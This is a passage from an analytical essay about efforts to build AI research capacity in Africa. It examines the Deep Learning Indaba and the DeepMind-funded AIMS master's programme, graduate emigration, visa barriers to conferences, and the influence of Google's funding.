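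The poster also does not explain how AIMS arrived at 74 percent, or whether a student who goes to Europe for a doctorate counts as having left. Graduates who lose touch with AIMS may be more likely to have left. The figure covers all of mathematics, and people with AI skills probably get more offers from abroad than most mathematicians do.

In principle, nearly all of the 26 percent who left could be future researchers. According to the European Mathematical Society, 35 percent of AIMS alumni are in further study, and four-fifths of those are taking doctorates, or 28 percent of all alumni. AIMS could therefore keep three-quarters of its graduates and still lose most of the people Paquet's argument is about. The real share of future researchers among those who left is surely smaller, since plenty of alumni work at African universities. AIMS South Africa counts 62 alumni of the network on the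 faculty of South African universities alone, and they are the kind of supervisors that the first Indaba's participants couldn't find.

Researchers also leave Africa for posts abroad. AIMS South Africa's *A Community Spanning 42 African Countries* celebrates Ludovic Tangpi, a 2010 graduate who became an assistant professor at Princeton. In July 2025, AIMS said goodbye to Emmanuel Dufourq, who was leaving for a data science post at the University of Northern Iowa (AIMS South Africa, 2025).

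AIMS does not seem to have published figures on where graduates of the AI for Science master's have gone, although three classes should have finished by now, so the only evidence is individual stories. Adjagba worked on tracking pathogens at a research centre at Stellenbosch, according to KRISP, a South African genomics institute. Daniel Rajaonarivelomanantsoa, the InstaDeep researcher, stayed in Africa, though not in South Africa.

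The Indaba can't settle the question either. According to its impact report, long-term outcomes have not, until now, been "systematically evidenced". Participants gave it 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers, but someone who had decided to study abroad could also have given it a high score. The organisers now plan to survey alumni after six and twelve months and to sort their alumni database by country. This may eventually show who left, but the surveys will come too early to catch people who finish a degree at home first.

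#### Jobs to come back to

Some of the Indaba's organisers helped found Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company that wants to attract African engineers back from abroad to work on problems that Silicon Valley neglects. *Repatriating Talent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Lelapa's first projects, including a translation and transcription service called Vulavula. When the article was published, Lelapa had raised $2.5 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures and Google's Jeff Dean. That is a little over half of what DeepMind set aside to train master's students. The article doesn't give the number of people the company had brought back.

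More than 74 percent of foreign-born students who take an AI doctorate in the United States stay there afterwards, which is a reason to act before people leave. Africans may differ from the average, but a 2022 survey cited in The Broodle's *One Startup's Plan to Help Africa Lure Back Its AI Talent* suggests a similar pattern. It covered company founders in Black in AI, a non-profit that supports black researchers in the field. Most were born in sub-Saharan Africa, and roughly half had gone to graduate school in North America and still lived there. If people settle abroad during the doctorate, funded doctoral places in Africa would probably keep more of them on the continent than a careers fair would.

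Vukosi Marivate, one of the Indaba's founders, told iAfrica that a lack of local investment had slowed progress. According to the same article, South Africa needs a real market for home-grown AI to keep its experts.

#### Whether emigration is a loss

University World News' *Africa's HE brain drain* calls the departure of academics "decapitalisation", or "capital flight conducted in human form", because African countries spend decades educating people and others benefit. It rejects the term "circulation", which people who are relaxed about emigration prefer because those who leave may come back, send money or create opportunities for others.

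The complaint is strongest when the public has paid, so it applies less to the AI for Science master's, which a foreign company funds. Even there, African taxpayers may well have paid for the degrees that students need to get in. The Indaba is good evidence for circulation, since its organisers in London had contacts that someone who had stayed in Pretoria would probably have lacked. But these organisers are emigrants who came back to help, and emigrants who didn't are easier to overlook.

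Some fellowships are designed to let researchers benefit from going abroad without Africa losing them permanently. In 2025, AIMS and Imperial College London advertised one for researchers who use AI in science, with a year in London followed by a year at AIMS. The order is sensible because the fellows already have a job in Africa when their year abroad ends.

Training people in Africa could either reduce emigration or increase it. A student who can take a good master's in Cape Town has one less reason to leave at 22, but the degree also makes a foreign university much more likely to admit that student at 23. The European Mathematical Society reports that half of the AIMS alumni who have taken or are taking a doctorate went straight from the master's. Many AIMS graduates take their doctorates overseas. Without more doctoral places and research jobs in Africa, the training could easily increase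 emigration overall.

Even then, the programme could leave Africa with more researchers than before. If the 74 percent retention rate held for AI for Science, 160 scholarships would leave about 118 graduates on the continent, at around $38,000 for each one who stayed. Some of them would have found training anyway, so the gain would be smaller. About 70 people start an application for every place at AIMS, so it must turn away many who are nearly as good as those it admits. AIMS could measure the gain by comparing where the two groups live and work five years later, which would show far more than the retention rate does.

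## Whether research participation gives Africa a say in AI's direction

Even if every graduate stayed in Africa, Africans might still have little influence over AI. A few American companies make the strongest models, and they decide what to build, who can use it and at what price. Someone can publish excellent research without affecting any of those decisions.

Paquet hasn't claimed otherwise, but he also hasn't explained how wider participation in research would lead to power. Several of his colleagues have said more about this, and they don't all want the same thing.

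### Skills, ownership and seats

Nando de Freitas, then a principal scientist at DeepMind, came closest to saying that research brings control. Fourie-Basson (2018) reports in *Africa needs fundamental research in machine learning* that he told the second Indaba that Africa needs fundamental research as well as applications, because big ideas come from fundamental research. He said people can build things only when they have "control over the big idea", and that the rest is "trial and error".

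Paquet calls for advanced skills, and he is probably right that people who understand why a method works can do more with it than people who copy it. But "control" seems too strong a word. Once researchers publish an idea, anyone can use it, and a company with more computers can often get more out of it than its inventors can. The Feynman line that Paquet likes to quote is only about understanding, a safer claim.

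Mohamed, whose 2017 report called for African "owners" and "shapers" of AI, later wrote much more directly about power. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) distinguish "metropoles", where power is concentrated, from the peripheries that depend on them, and suggest that today's technology corporations are metropoles. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. Stronger data protection laws might have prevented this, but more Kenyan papers at NeurIPS would not have.

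Mohamed and colleagues care about who "sits at the table" when governments and companies set the rules. They also want developers to design systems together with the communities that will use them, and to keep questioning their own assumptions. They admit that dividing the world into metropoles and peripheries can oversimplify it. Their criticism covers companies like DeepMind, where two of the three, Mohamed and William Isaac, worked.

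Vukosi Marivate puts more weight on ownership. He told Forbes Africa, in an interview quoted by iAfrica, that if Africans don't build their own capacity, "it is somebody else doing it on your behalf, for their own reasons". He helped found Lelapa AI and Masakhane, a volunteer network that builds tools for African languages. In *2026, the year we shine*, Marivate (2025) wrote that African researchers were "no longer waiting for inclusion" and asked African funders to invest more. Nyalleng Moorosi, another organiser of the first Indaba, made a similar case in *Better data sets won't solve the problem*, a short piece in *Nature*. Moorosi (2024) pointed out that big companies' language models consistently do worse in African languages, and called for AI for Africa to be developed in Africa.

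African governments adopted the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) in Accra that July. According to the OECD's summary, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the plan runs from 2025 to 2030 and covers skills, investment, risks and international cooperation. Forty-nine countries later endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI, which announced a $60 billion fund and a council to promote AI and its governance, according to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance also asks that Africans get a fair share of the economic value when AI developers use their data and knowledge.

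These demands are compatible in principle, but they compete for the same budgets. A government that can't afford a doctoral programme, a data centre and a competent regulator all at once has to choose which kind of influence it wants. Paquet's programmes provide skills, which may later help with ownership and seats, but only if several other things go right.

### From a paper to a decision

In the hopeful account, good papers by Africans lead to research jobs in Africa. With enough computing power, the people in those jobs build models, and companies turn the models into products. Governments can then consult local experts when they make rules, and local industries give them some weight in negotiations.

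A paper can shape AI on its own, because other researchers may adopt its method. A group in Cape Town could change how a company in California trains its next model, but the company would still decide what to use the model for.

*Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) reports that participants in discussions at a 2024 symposium on machine learning in health complained that NeurIPS and similar conferences often value new methods and larger datasets above practical benefit. If they are right, African groups that follow Paquet's advice and aim for these conferences may have to accept the field's priorities before they can change them.

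Many African researchers never submit papers to the leading conferences on language technology. One reason may be that research assessors in many African countries still strongly favour journals, according to *The Rise of AfricaNLP*. Paquet made a similar complaint about South Africa in 2017.

The World Bank's *From the margins to the center* notes that a shortage of AI jobs often pushes the most talented people abroad. The Africans with the most influence over leading AI systems may therefore be the ones who left. A researcher inside DeepMind can object to a plan before the company carries it out, which a professor in Pretoria usually can't do. But the researcher ultimately answers to the company, so hiring more Africans in London would give some Africans a voice without giving African institutions one.

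Researchers who stay need computers. In April 2026 the African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed how Africa could assert sovereignty over AI. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, said that without massive investment in electricity, connectivity and computing, such ambitions would "remain aspirational". Chasi (2026), in *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation*, a post on the Indaba's website, names Cassava Technologies and three other ventures working to provide AI infrastructure and computing priced in local currency. That should help people run experiments, though training a model to compete with the American leaders takes vastly more computing. Smaller models are a more realistic goal, and Lelapa AI has released one for African languages, called InkubaLM.

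Most African companies will probably build on models from elsewhere, which makes ownership complicated. Chasi, who founded a technology company herself, warns developers against taking a model licensed for non-commercial use, adding "a few layers" and releasing the result on looser terms, because the company that trained the original could take action against them. She also tells founders to study what people already do and improve on it, because otherwise "others will step into the gap". Her advice concerns law and business, which a machine learning degree doesn't teach.

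Research has most visibly led to a seat on a policy body. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Marivate to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of 40 members chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The members serve until February 2029, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* also lists people from Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda. Marivate would hardly have been a candidate without his research and the organisations he had helped build. The Deep Learning Indaba counts his appointment as evidence of its influence, but admits that its activities and measurement are least developed in that area.

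But the panel assesses evidence and doesn't make rules. It presented a preliminary report to governments in Geneva in July 2026. Marivate told Forbes Africa beforehand that he didn't expect the process to produce a single global framework, but he thought bringing in more points of view was worthwhile in itself. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests are largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

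Governments can also use power without much AI research. At the 2019 G20 summit, South Africa, India and Indonesia refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they felt it did not represent their interests. Mohamed, Png and Isaac cite this as a sign of how rich countries dominate such talks, but it also shows that a country can refuse. Local researchers would help a government work out when to refuse and what to propose instead. This is a more modest role than de Freitas had in mind, but a country could take it on within a few years and without a frontier model.

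### Visas

Many African researchers can't get to the conferences where people in the field meet and present their work. According to Citi Newsroom, Canada initially refused visas to about 30 people, most of them from African countries, who planned to attend the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2024, participants at the health symposium reported waits of more than two years for a US visa interview in some countries.

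Nearly 200 young mathematicians with posts at African universities won travel grants to attend the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. In June the African Mathematical Union (2026) announced that the overwhelming majority would miss it, mainly because they could not get visas. They had jobs and funding and had been selected competitively, so neither poverty nor weak research explains their absence. The union wants future hosts to show that they can let participants in.

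Machine learning researchers face the same US entry restrictions as other travellers. A US court struck down a freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries in August 2026, but the wider travel ban remained in force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. The ruling does little for someone visiting for a week. The restrictions were still stopping travellers in November, when Zambia and the Republic of the Congo withdrew their contestants from the Miss Universe pageant in Puerto Rico, a US territory. Premium Times' *Africa* (2026) reports that Nigeria's contestant got in despite partial restrictions on the country, so the effect varies by country and perhaps by chance.

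NeurIPS has spread its December 2026 meeting over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which gives people some choice of which country to enter. But the organisers have scheduled the new Africa in AI workshop only in Atlanta. A separate event for researchers from the Global South (poorer countries generally) will take place in Sydney and Paris, according to Cintas and colleagues. NeurIPS will stream both events.

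The visa application process also favours people who have travelled before. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* advises applicants for Australian business visas to include evidence of earlier trips abroad, which a student going to a first conference may not have. It warns workshop authors who need US visas that they will very likely get a decision too late if they wait to hear whether their paper has been accepted. It therefore advises them to register and apply before they hear, though NeurIPS gives early applicants longer to cancel. Black in AI used to help with travel costs, but it announced in *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) that it was pausing its grants and its NeurIPS workshop for 2025.

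An author who can't travel to a conference still has a published paper but misses the chance to meet future employers and collaborators, which can matter more than the paper. The Indaba, for example, grew partly out of a conversation between Paquet and Mohamed at NIPS in 2016.

Holding meetings in Africa solves only part of the problem. Chasi writes that the difficulty of reaching Lagos for the 2026 Indaba still depended largely on a person's passport and resources.

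### Google's money

Google sponsors the Indaba, funds the AI for Science master's and the lecturer training, and employs Paquet. If the aim is for Africans to have a say in AI independently of the companies that dominate it, this is an obvious problem.

Google's money can affect research and teaching even if Google doesn't interfere. A student who hopes for a job at DeepMind has a reason not to criticise it. A lecturer who has a free course on language models may teach that instead of something a local hospital or farm needs more. Programmes that a company pays for can also end when its priorities change.

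Google also works with African governments. The African Union (2026) announced in February that its Commission had signed an agreement with the company to build "sovereign digital capacity". The agreement covers AI policy as well as infrastructure, skills and research. Alongside it, Google announced a training programme for African public officials, some of whom may one day have to regulate the company.

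Criticism of corporate power in AI is easy to find at the Indaba. Rabothata (2026) reports in *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection* that a keynote speaker in Lagos described a field increasingly shaped by a small number of powerful organisations. (Rabothata names her as Melanie Mitchell, but Marivate, who also spoke there, names Margaret Mitchell.) Google Research's own guide to the meeting lists a workshop on building AI agents in Africa "without Frontier-Model Dependency". So sponsorship has not kept the subject off the programme, but criticism of the Indaba's own sponsors is harder to find. Chasi, for instance, writes about Big Tech's licences but not about its donations.

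Paquet does not seem to have answered the objection publicly, but the Indaba's supporters have several replies. The best is that it has many funders. In 2025 it had 38, including the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, Apple and Microsoft, and the largest gave less than 15 percent of the annual budget. However, the Indaba lists Google and Google DeepMind as separate donors. If it also counted them separately when calculating that figure, together they could have given up to nearly 30 percent. Most of the best-known donors are from outside Africa, so having many of them protects the Indaba if one leaves, but not if foreign interest declines generally. Marivate's call for African funders addresses that weakness.

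Another reply is that volunteers run the meeting, 67 of them in 2025, but some are not independent of the sponsors. Paquet and Mohamed, both trustees, work for DeepMind. Google Research's guide to its involvement in the 2026 meeting lists them along with the chairs of the sponsorship and awards committees, who presumably work for Google too. Volunteers acting in good faith can still find it hard to turn down their employer's money.

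African hosts give the Indaba some further independence. Universities and local committees in a different country help to stage it each year. Marivate (2026) writes in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* that it will return to South Africa in 2027 and that countries will bid to host it from 2028. A country that bids may contribute its own money and expect some influence in return, although bidding could also favour richer countries.

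If Google left, the teaching material would survive best. The Indaba's tutorials and the AI Research Foundations course are free online, and a lecturer who has learned to teach the course can keep teaching it, change it or drop it.

Turning down foreign money would not make African research independent unless someone else paid for it. Marivate blames Africa's weak position in AI on its own under-investment in research, and warns that Africans will be "just spectators" if everything accumulates in one place. Foreign money could worsen that under-investment by letting governments delay funding research themselves, but students who need scholarships this year can't wait for government funding.

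The master's at AIMS is much more vulnerable to losing its funding than the Indaba, because DeepMind alone funds the scholarships. If the company did not renew its grant, AIMS would have to raise about $1.1 million a year elsewhere to keep the programme at its planned size.
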